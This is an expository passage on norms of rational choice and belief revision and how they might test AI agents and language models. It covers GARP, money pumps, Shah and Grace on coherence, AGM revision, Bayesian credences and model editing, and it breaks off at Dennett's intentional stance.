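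Completeness and Transitivity are enough to assign utilities to a finite set of options, but these utilities represent only the order of the options, not the size of the differences between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this limitation with two gambles, each with even odds. The first has outcomes with utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has outcomes with utilities of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second gamble's average rises to 5, which is higher than the first's.

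Many people violate Independence, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains as the rule that an outcome unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence it. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences, because the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

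The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. A lookup table can satisfy all four axioms, and so can a program that stores no utilities. But it matters whether a preference is a pattern of choice or a judgement that explains the choice. An agent with two options has to end up with one of them, so Completeness is almost automatic for patterns of choice, but it is doubtful for judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements, and on that view an agent's pattern of responses is only evidence of whether it meets the standard. Many of them also drop Completeness and require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms.

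### Money pumps

The usual argument for Transitivity is that somebody could drain money from an agent that violates it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 who is considering three contracts:

- **A:** a full professorship at $5,000
- **B:** an associate professorship at $5,500
- **C:** an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500 of salary. But the candidate prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The candidate starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

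This argument has a gap, because a candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. Suppose that only the final swap, from B to A, costs money. The candidate can foresee that accepting B would mean paying for that swap and ending up with A and $20 less, which is worse than keeping C. The candidate therefore swaps A for C, refuses B and loses nothing.

Gustafsson closes the gap by putting the costly offer at the start. In terms of the contracts, the dean announces the following plan:

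1. The candidate may pay $20 to keep A, which ends the negotiation.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and accepting ends the negotiation.
3. If the candidate refuses again, the dean offers C in exchange for A, and the candidate either accepts or keeps A for free.

At step 3 the candidate would take C. At step 2 the real choice is therefore between B and C, and the candidate would take B. At step 1 the real choice is between B and paying $20 for A, so the candidate pays. Foresight now leads the candidate to pay for A, which they could have had free by refusing every offer. Since the payment ends the negotiation, the argument also doesn't depend on the candidate still trusting their own judgement after making a mistake.

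Gustafsson agrees that paying at step 1 is sensible, given what the candidate would do later. He criticizes the structure of the candidate's preferences, which keeps the candidate from getting the free option.

The candidate could also resolve to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. A designer can easily program a machine to refuse every offer. But such a machine keeps A at step 3 when it could have C, so it no longer acts on the preference for C over A that caused the problem.

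Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps against agents that violate Completeness, Transitivity or Independence, but only something close to one for Continuity. These arguments show that such an agent would lose money in some possible situation, but they don't show that it will ever be in one.

### Revealed preference

A tester often can't find out an agent's preferences and has only a record of its choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on such records. If an agent buys bundle *x* when it could have afforded bundle *y*, it reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Under Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, it must then never buy *y* when it could have afforded *x*.

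This condition compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss a cycle of three or more. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) covers cycles of any length. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes it as a test for language models, since the tester doesn't need to know any correct answers. Let *x*<sub>*t*</sub> be the bundle that the agent bought at prices *p*<sub>*t*</sub>, and let *p*<sub>*t*</sub> · *x*<sub>*s*</sub> be what another bundle would have cost at those prices. The agent directly reveals a preference for *x*<sub>*t*</sub> over *x*<sub>*s*</sub> if

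$$p_t \cdot x_s \;\leq\; p_t \cdot x_t$$

The agent indirectly reveals a preference for *x*<sub>*t*</sub> over *x*<sub>*s*</sub> if a chain of such comparisons leads from *x*<sub>*t*</sub> to *x*<sub>*s*</sub>. GARP requires that if the agent has revealed this preference, directly or indirectly, it never bought *x*<sub>*s*</sub> at prices where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> was cheaper.

Suppose a program buys pens and notebooks for an office and spends $10 a week. In week one, pens cost $1 and notebooks cost $2. In week two, the prices are swapped. The table shows one program that fails GARP and one that passes.

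| Program | Week | Bought (pens, notebooks) | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | One | (2, 4) | $10 | $8 |
| Inconsistent | Two | (4, 2) | $10 | $8 |
| Consistent | One | (4, 3) | $10 | $11 |
| Consistent | Two | (3, 4) | $10 | $11 |

The inconsistent program reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2) in week one and the reverse in week two. Each time, the bundle it turned down was $2 cheaper, so indifference can't explain the choices. In each week, the consistent program couldn't afford the bundle it bought in the other week, so its purchases reveal no preference between the two.

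### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right test for maximising a single utility function. As Andrews sets out the theorem, a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the quantity of goods would have led to all of them. Both conditions hold exactly when there are utilities *u*<sub>*t*</sub> and positive numbers λ<sub>*t*</sub>, one of each for every purchase, such that for all *s* and *t*

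$$u_s - u_t \;\leq\; \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

For the inconsistent program, these inequalities become *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>2</sub>. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible because both λs are positive. For the consistent program, the inequalities hold when both utilities are 10 and both λs are 1. These numbers also give one of many utility functions that explain its purchases: the smaller of (pens + 2 × notebooks) and (2 × pens + notebooks). The two expressions give a bundle's cost in week one and in week two, so no bundle that costs $10 in either week can score above 10. The program's purchases score exactly 10 in both weeks.

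The theorem holds in both directions, so if a program's purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of those purchases could show that it isn't maximising some utility function. Andrews sees this as an advantage over tests that check for only a few selected signs of inconsistency.

An agent either passes GARP or fails it, so Afriat later added a measure of how badly it fails, the efficiency index (CCEI). To compute it, a tester multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1 and counts a bundle as affordable only if it fits the reduced budget. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the purchases pass GARP. For the inconsistent program, each of the two comparisons holds only if $8 fits within 10*e* dollars. The comparisons contradict each other whenever *e* is above 0.8, so the index is 0.8. In each week, the program could have spent 20% less and bought a bundle that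 its choice in the other week ranks higher.

The index can miss a violation when a bundle the agent didn't choose costs exactly as much as the budget. Suppose a program spends its whole budget each week, buying (2, 4) for $10 in week one and (4, 3) for $11 in week two. At week-one prices, (4, 3) would also have cost $10, and at week-two prices, (2, 4) would have cost $8. This violates GARP, but an arbitrarily small reduction of the week-one budget removes one of the comparisons, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that this problem has zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the agent spends its whole budget each time, and each choice depends only on the current prices and budget.

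Other measures calculate how much money a trader could in principle extract from the agent. Suppose a trader could supply the inconsistent program at either week's prices. They would buy (4, 2) for $8 at week-one prices and sell it to the program for $10 in week two. They would also buy (2, 4) for $8 at week-two prices and sell it to the program for $10 in week one. The trader would make a profit of $4 from the $20 the program spends. Andrews notes that such measures are above zero exactly when GARP fails, but can jump when the agent changes its purchases only slightly.

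Passing GARP doesn't show that an agent maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets $1, it spends $7 on 3 rain tickets and 1 dry ticket. When the prices are reversed, it spends $10 on 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. It passes GARP because the second bundle would have cost $8 at the first prices, more than the $7 it spent. But it bought fewer rain tickets when they were cheaper and it had more to spend. No fixed estimate of the chance of rain can explain this if the agent values each extra dollar no more than the one before. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test that detects such cases. Andrews recommends it for checking whether an agent's beliefs and preferences work together.

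### Whether choices alone can be inconsistent

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can call a set of choices inconsistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims, because acts, unlike statements, can't contradict each other on their own. In one of his examples, a guest wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one, so he takes nothing when there is one apple in the basket and takes an apple when there are two. Both choices serve his aims, yet they look inconsistent by the usual rules, since adding a second apple shouldn't make the first one better than nothing.

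This also applies to the pens and notebooks. The program that failed GARP bought more of whichever item was more expensive, which makes sense if it treats a high price as a sign of quality. The test assumes that the program prefers having more pens and notebooks, and that prices matter only because they limit what it can buy. Afriat's theorem includes the first part of this assumption by requiring utility to rise with the quantity of goods. Without this requirement, a program that was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything and pass.

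Sen is therefore right that the test depends on assumptions about the agent's aims, but these are much weaker than a performance measure. The tester doesn't need to know how many pens a notebook is worth to the program, or whether the office needs either. With an artificial agent, the tester may also be able to ask its designer whether price was meant to count.

### Redescribing the options

Sen's guest becomes consistent once we treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. But redescribing options in this way can make any choices count as consistent. The candidate with the three contracts could claim to dislike "paying for A when I could have kept it for free", and so have a reason to refuse the dean's costly offer. The purchasing program could treat a notebook bought in week one as a different good from one bought in week two, and then no two of its purchases would ever be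 inconsistent.

John Broome accepts redescribing an option when the situation changes what the agent is choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a buyer who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and so may end up with cyclic preferences. Broome thinks the example doesn't refute Transitivity. If the comparison affects how the buyer sees a car, he argues, the description of that option should include this. If it doesn't, the car's desirability shouldn't change from one comparison to the next.

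Gustafsson offers a rule for deciding which descriptions to allow. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference between paying $20 for A and paying $20 for A when it could have been free, so the candidate's excuse fails. The guest's excuse seems fine, since it isn't irrational to care whether others get an apple.

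This rule keeps the axioms from being empty, but it requires someone to judge which differences it is rational to care about. The theory was supposed to avoid such judgements about the agent's desires. Andrews has to make similar judgements in his proposal for language models. He counts it as an inconsistency if a model chooses differently when the same problem is reworded, but he suggests giving the model one role, such as forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role.

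### Whether every agent passes

The AI researcher Rohin Shah takes redescription to its limit. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, supposes that an observer knows an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the world. This is its complete response pattern. Let *h* be a history and *a* an action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent's policy is to take } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

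The agent gets 1 at every step, and any other policy would get less, so the agent maximises *U* whatever it does. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal. If every possible agent maximises some utility function, but not every agent pursues goals, then maximising a utility function doesn't show that an agent has goals. More generally, nobody can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without further assumptions.

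The purchasing program can still fail GARP because GARP applies to a narrower kind of utility function that depends only on the pens and notebooks and stays the same from week to week. Shah's function can also depend on the week, so it can give a point for buying (2, 4) in week one and another for buying (4, 2) in week two. He makes the same point about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is "not very interesting" when an outcome is a whole history of the world. The theorem is more informative when an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences concern only such states.

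Grace (2021) gives the main reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that looking coherent from outside isn't enough. In her example, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. An observer could say that the program simply likes this sequence of deals. But if it has separate internal preferences for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own preferences. Both the program and the people who built it therefore have a reason to change it.

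Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off, once its couple agrees.

She also argues that Shah's conclusion is about what is logically possible, while what matters is which behaviour is likely. A program that resolves its conflicting preferences will probably become a less wasteful version of itself, not a system whose goal is to perform one exact series of twitches. She therefore expects pressure towards coherence to make agents pursue goals more effectively on average. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people have remained incoherent about choices like Allais's despite having had a very long time to improve. She concedes that the argument may not apply to a system without anything like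 preferences.

Grace's reply makes coherence depend partly on how an agent is built inside. Two programs could be disposed to accept the same deals on every occasion, including the gym deals, even though only one of them has conflicting preferences inside. Someone who follows Samuelson has to give both the same verdict. Shah also thinks an observer can learn something from an agent's inner organisation that can't be learned from its coherence. If an agent contains an explicit utility function and maximises its expected value, he expects it to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside an agent has to be fairly simple.

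### How often random choices pass

A test can rule out some behaviour and still be too easy to pass. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by simulating buyers who choose at random from the budgets in a test, and counting how often they violate GARP. If random buyers nearly always pass, an agent's pass is weak evidence that it chooses consistently.

Suppose a random buyer in the office supplies example spends the whole $10 in each of the two weeks and is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line. Its week-one bundle would also be affordable in week two if it contains at most 3⅓ pens out of a possible 10, which has a probability of 1/3. The probability that its week-two bundle would be affordable in week one is also 1/3. The buyer violates GARP only if both happen, so it fails 1 time in 9 and passes about 89% of the time.

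The consistent program's pass is therefore weak evidence that it has stable preferences. The inconsistent program's index of 0.8 is more informative because it is low for this test. A random buyer would score below it only 4% of the time.

The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the choice of budgets. If the prices stayed the same and only the budget changed, a buyer that always spent everything couldn't fail. If the tester repeated the two-week test with ten separate pairs of goods, a random buyer would have about a 31% chance of passing every time, and with fifty pairs the chance would be about 0.3%. Human subjects get tired long before that, but a tester can give a language model thousands of such problems at little cost. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Andrews expects GARP to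 be more demanding when there are more goods and more budgets than in the tests designed for people.

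## Rationality as consistent belief revision

A delivery robot could keep the same estimate of the chance of a trolley whatever its sensors report and still pass every test of consistent choice, because all its choices would fit one set of preferences. The fourth standard rules this out by requiring that an agent's beliefs be consistent with each other at any one time and change in the right way when the agent learns something.

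Two theories describe consistent belief revision. AGM theory deals with full beliefs, which an agent either holds or doesn't, while Bayesian theory deals with credences, or degrees of belief.

### The AGM theory

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the AGM theory, named after their initials, in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it partly to Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on changes in legal codes.

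The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set *K*, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows logically from it. In symbols, *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of". An agent can change its belief set in three ways:

- **Expansion**, *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough sentences that the rest no longer imply *p*, and adds nothing.
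- **Revision**, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The agent first gives up the belief that *p* is false, if it has that belief, and then adds *p*.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives an example with three beliefs: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and John and Pedro are compatriots. If compatriots are people born in the same country, it follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Expansion would leave it with a contradiction, so it has to revise. It first gives up the belief that Massaguassú isn't in Brazil, which means dropping at least one of the three beliefs that led to it. If it drops the belief that John and Pedro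 are compatriots and then adds that Massaguassú is in Brazil, it has to conclude that they aren't compatriots.

Logic doesn't determine which of the three beliefs the agent should give up. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should first give up its least "entrenched" beliefs, meaning those least useful for inquiry and deliberation. The agent should normally give up a belief about a single fact before a belief in a law of nature, because the law explains more.

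### The eight postulates

AGM revision has six basic postulates and two supplementary ones.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes everything that follows from its new beliefs. | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) |
| Success | The agent believes the new information. | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from the new information and its old beliefs. | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* |
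| Vacuity | If the new information doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent just adds it and keeps them all. | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* |
| Consistency | The new beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself. | If *p* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *p* |
| Extensionality | The wording of the new information makes no difference. | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* |
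| Superexpansion | Learning *p* and *q* together leads to no beliefs beyond those from revising by *p* and then adding *q*. | *K* ∗ (*p* & *q*) ⊆ (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* |
| Subexpansion | If *q* is compatible with the beliefs after revising by *p*, learning both together leads to all the beliefs from revising by *p* and then adding *q*. | If ¬*q* ∉ *K* ∗ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* ⊆ *K* ∗ (*p* & *q*) |

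These rules for revising beliefs are norms, so a person who breaks them isn't a counterexample. In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) says that a revision that breaks them is simply irrational.

As with the earlier standards, a lookup table could pass, but an observer would first have to credit it with beliefs.

### Ordering the possibilities

AGM revision has an equivalent description in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete and consistent account of how things might be. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) sets out the theorem that a method of revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if it works as follows. The agent orders all the worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed, and the most plausible are exactly those in which all its current beliefs are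 true. When it learns *p*, it takes the most plausible of the worlds in which *p* is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

The next table shows one possible ordering for the example. A lower rank means a more plausible world, and every world that isn't in the table has a rank above 3.

| Rank | John born in Portugal | Pedro born in Massaguassú | Compatriots | Massaguassú is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
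| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Portugal |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brazil |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Brazil |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Brazil |

When the agent learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil, it moves to the world at rank 1 and stops believing that the two men are compatriots. If it learned at the same time that they are compatriots, it would move to rank 2 and conclude that Pedro was born somewhere else. If ranks 1 and 2 were tied, learning that Massaguassú is in Brazil would lead it to conclude that either the men are not compatriots or Pedro was born somewhere else, but not which.

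The postulates allow any such ordering, including foolish ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that satisfies the AGM postulates but discards all its old beliefs whenever something contradicts one of them. A robot built this way would forget its map of the whole building if it found one door unexpectedly open. Some researchers have therefore added a condition that protects beliefs unrelated to the new information.

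The theory also puts few constraints on a second revision, since the first produces new beliefs but no new ordering. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997 that learning *p* shouldn't change the order among the worlds where *p* is true, or among those where it is false. This leaves open how far the first group moves relative to the second, and researchers disagree about that.

### Credences and Bayes's rule

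A robot with an unreliable sensor needs something finer than full belief. In Bayesian theory, its credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, its credence that a door is locked and its credence that the door isn't locked must add up to 1. When it learns *s*, Bayes's rule gives its new credence in any claim *x*:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{P(s \;\&\; x)}{P(s)}$$

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.3 that a door is locked, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time whether or not the door is locked. The sensor reports "locked". The robot's earlier credence that the door would be locked and the sensor would report this was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Its credence in a false report of "locked" was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Its new credence is therefore

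$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.07} \approx 0.79$$

This is below 0.9 because the robot initially thought the door was probably unlocked. A second report of "locked" would raise the credence to about 0.97 if the sensor's errors are independent. If the first report had been "unlocked", the credence would have fallen to about 0.05.

Treating full belief as a high credence does not easily reconcile the two theories. Suppose full belief means a credence above 0.95. Two claims can each have a credence of 0.96 while their conjunction has only 0.94, so the agent would believe each claim but not the conjunction, which violates Closure. Defining full belief as a credence of 1 avoids this problem, but Bayes's rule can never lower a credence of 1, so the agent could never give up a full belief, whereas AGM agents regularly do.

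### Dutch books

The best-known argument for coherent credences resembles the money pump. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that the door is locked and also 0.6 that it isn't. The robot should then regard $60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the door is locked, and for one that pays $100 if it isn't. If the robot buys both, it spends $120 and gets back $100 whether or not the door is locked. These bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

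A similar argument supports Bayes's rule. Suppose the robot's credences are coherent, but it plans to jump to 0.9 if the sensor reports "locked", instead of 0.79. A trader who knows this can make three deals:

1. Before the report, the trader buys a ticket from the robot for $79.41. It pays $100 if the door is locked, and the robot refunds the price if the sensor reports "unlocked".
2. Also before the report, the robot pays the trader $1.70 for a ticket that pays $5 if the sensor reports "locked". This is a fair price, since the robot's credence in that report is 0.34.
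3. If the report is "locked", the trader sells the first ticket back to the robot for $90.

The robot loses $1.70 if the sensor reports "unlocked" and $7.29 if it reports "locked".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists Dutch book arguments as "an attempted foundation". They share a weakness with money pumps, since a robot can avoid losing money this way by never betting. They also don't address whether credences are accurate, so a robot can be perfectly coherent while being 99% sure that every open door is locked.

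### Belief in every consequence

No finite machine can fully meet the requirements of either theory. An AGM agent is logically omniscient, which means it believes every consequence of its beliefs. If it believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, it also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens did, along with infinitely many other consequences. A Bayesian agent must be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Ranking possible worlds is also hard, because 100 independent yes-or-no facts give 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, worlds. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

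Levi answered by reading a belief set as everything an agent is committed to believing, not everything it actually believes. This makes the theory more plausible as a description, but the machine still has a commitment it can't fulfil. Anyone who holds that "ought implies can" will object to that as well.

Others replace the belief set with a belief base, a limited list of sentences that the agent believes independently of one another. The agent drops a derived belief when its support disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't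 support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. They started with the same beliefs, so an observer who knew only those beliefs couldn't have predicted the difference.

A belief base also makes contradictions less disastrous. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a belief set with one contradiction contains every sentence in the language and can't be repaired. An agent with a contradictory belief base can become consistent again by removing a few sentences.

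Even with a short list, the agent needs time to work out what implies what. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent shouldn't spend all its effort on keeping its beliefs coherent if this stops it from pursuing its other goals. By the standard of bounded optimality, then, some incoherence can be rational. A robot that finds an unexpected trolley should work out whether its route is blocked, but it can probably wait to work out how the trolley affects next week's deliveries.

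### Accepting whatever comes last

The most controversial postulate is Success, which requires the agent to accept any new information, however absurd. Booth and Varzinczak give the example of hearing somebody say, "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A sensible listener might withhold judgment at first, then accept the claim after learning that the king had visited a local school.

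Researchers have proposed several ways to relax Success. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects anything that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises its beliefs only if the new sentence belongs to a set of credible sentences. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of the new information.

Booth and Varzinczak add a version that fits the example of lunch with the king. Standard credibility-limited revision assumes that anything that follows from a credible sentence is also credible. "The king had lunch with my nephew" follows from "the king visited the school and had lunch with my nephew", so if the longer claim is credible, the shorter one must be too. Booth and Varzinczak drop this assumption, so an agent can reject a claim on its own but accept it with an explanation. They also consider keeping Success and giving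 up Consistency, so that the strange claim makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent until it gets clarification.

For the robot at the door, part of the problem goes away if we describe its input as "the sensor reported 'locked'", which it can accept without accepting that the door is locked. Bayes's rule then determines how much weight to give the report. But the rule still makes the robot certain of what the sensor reported, so the same problem arises if the robot might misread its sensor.

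### Finding a language model's credences

Applying these norms to a language model requires knowing its credences. A language model produces probabilities, but these are probabilities that a particular token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text, not that a claim is true.

Hofweber and colleagues link the two with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The basic idea is to ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and see how probable it makes the answer "yes". This needs two corrections. The model might agree in other words, such as "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", so they add up the probabilities of all the answers that express assent, as(*p*), and do the same for dissent, ds(*p*). The model might also avoid the question, so they leave out answers that do neither. The credence is then

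$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{as}(p)}{\text{as}(p) + \text{ds}(p)}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a door is locked, and it gives a total probability of 0.5 to all forms of assent, 0.25 to all forms of dissent, and 0.25 to replies such as "I can't answer that". Its credence that the door is locked is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough for practical purposes.

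They exclude answers like "I am quite sure that *p*" to keep a model's credence separate from its stated confidence. Whether the two match is a further test of its rationality. They also concede that the definition covers only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that can lie.

The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. The same model might get a credence of 0.5 that the door isn't locked, and its two credences would then add up to 1.17 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues would treat this as a fault in the model, not in their definition. They need to, because a definition that made every model coherent couldn't show that any model was irrational. However, a model that tends to answer "yes" would get high credences for both a claim and its negation, and it's hard to say whether that is incoherent belief or just a quirk of how it answers questions.

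### Why the norms apply to some models and not others

According to Hofweber and colleagues, norms of coherence apply to a model only if part of the function of its internal states is to be true. They reject the quicker argument that language models have beliefs because they obviously know things and knowledge is a kind of belief. We can learn about words from a dictionary and about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

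They also argue that an accurate internal picture of the world would not be enough to give a pure text predictor beliefs, because a false but simpler picture would serve it better if it led to better predictions.

Besides rewards for truthful answers, they describe two ways truth could become part of the function of a model's states. One is to connect the model to the world through something like a camera, so that its states respond to what is there. The other is to train it on text that people selected because it was true. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't give the states this function.

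To extend the norms from full beliefs to credences, Hofweber and colleagues use the philosopher James Joyce's 1998 argument. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between an agent's credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. The robot with a credence of 0.6 in both "locked" and "not locked" scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however the world turns out. The argument doesn't rely on bets, but it applies only to agents for which accuracy matters, and a pure text predictor isn't one.

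This account surprisingly implies that whether a network has beliefs depends on its history. Imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained on text that people chose for its truth and the other on the same text chosen for its style. They would give the same answers, yet only the first could have beliefs or be irrational. A philosopher who explains functions by their origins may accept this, but it means that no test of the finished networks could tell them apart.

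Hofweber and colleagues are more cautious about change over time. They hold that Bayes's rule doesn't yet apply to language models because it's unclear what would count as evidence for one. If an engineer retrains a model to adopt a new belief, the model isn't responding to a reason, though the norms of coherence still apply to the result. Their caution seems less convincing when a model reads a sensor's report through a connected tool and changes its answer, since the report seems to serve as evidence.

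Even where the norms apply, a failure can be hard to interpret. If a model is trained on contradictory text and then rewarded for truth, the two stages of training conflict. When the model contradicts itself, it may be violating the coherence norm or faithfully reproducing its training text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that experimenters need to train models on text whose consistency they control.

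### What a rational edit would be

Hase and colleagues built such a text to study model editing, which means changing a trained model, usually by adjusting its weights, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The hard part is deciding what else should change.

Often nobody knows what else a model should believe after one of its beliefs is edited. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. The right conclusion depends on which worlds are most plausible, and the edit doesn't specify that. It also depends on the model's other beliefs, which Hase and colleagues say earlier work on editing had ignored. A conclusion that seems strange might be reasonable for a model with unusual background beliefs.

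It is also unclear where to make the change. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by being certain to produce the words "I am 80% sure". Raising the answer's probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged. And if a model imitates many authors instead of having one set of beliefs, an edit might change the beliefs of only one imagined author.

To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues invented a world in which some facts make others likely. For example, where people studied affects what work they are likely to do. They trained a small language model on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model calculates the probability that a person has a particular job by averaging over the places where the person might have studied. Suppose there are two schools, and 60% of one school's graduates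 are architects and 10% of the other's. If an edit raises the probability that Arthur went to the first school from 0.05 to 0.95, the probability that he is an architect should rise from 0.125 to 0.575.

The language model learned the edited facts, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. Hase and colleagues tested one editing method on a model so small that it apparently hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and they note that a larger one might do better. The failure also needn't be the model's fault, because nothing in its training had required it to revise beliefs, so there may have been no such ability for the edit to use. Hase and colleagues add that if a language model is more like a database than an agent, the people who maintain it are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

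## The view that the pattern of behaviour is enough

Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, whatever it is made of and however it works. On this view, whether a language model is an agent or a database depends on its behaviour. Computer scientists and philosophers have defended versions of this view for machines and for committees.

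### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's usual example was a chess-playing computer. He said somebody could predict its next move from three "stances", which Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique of Dennett.

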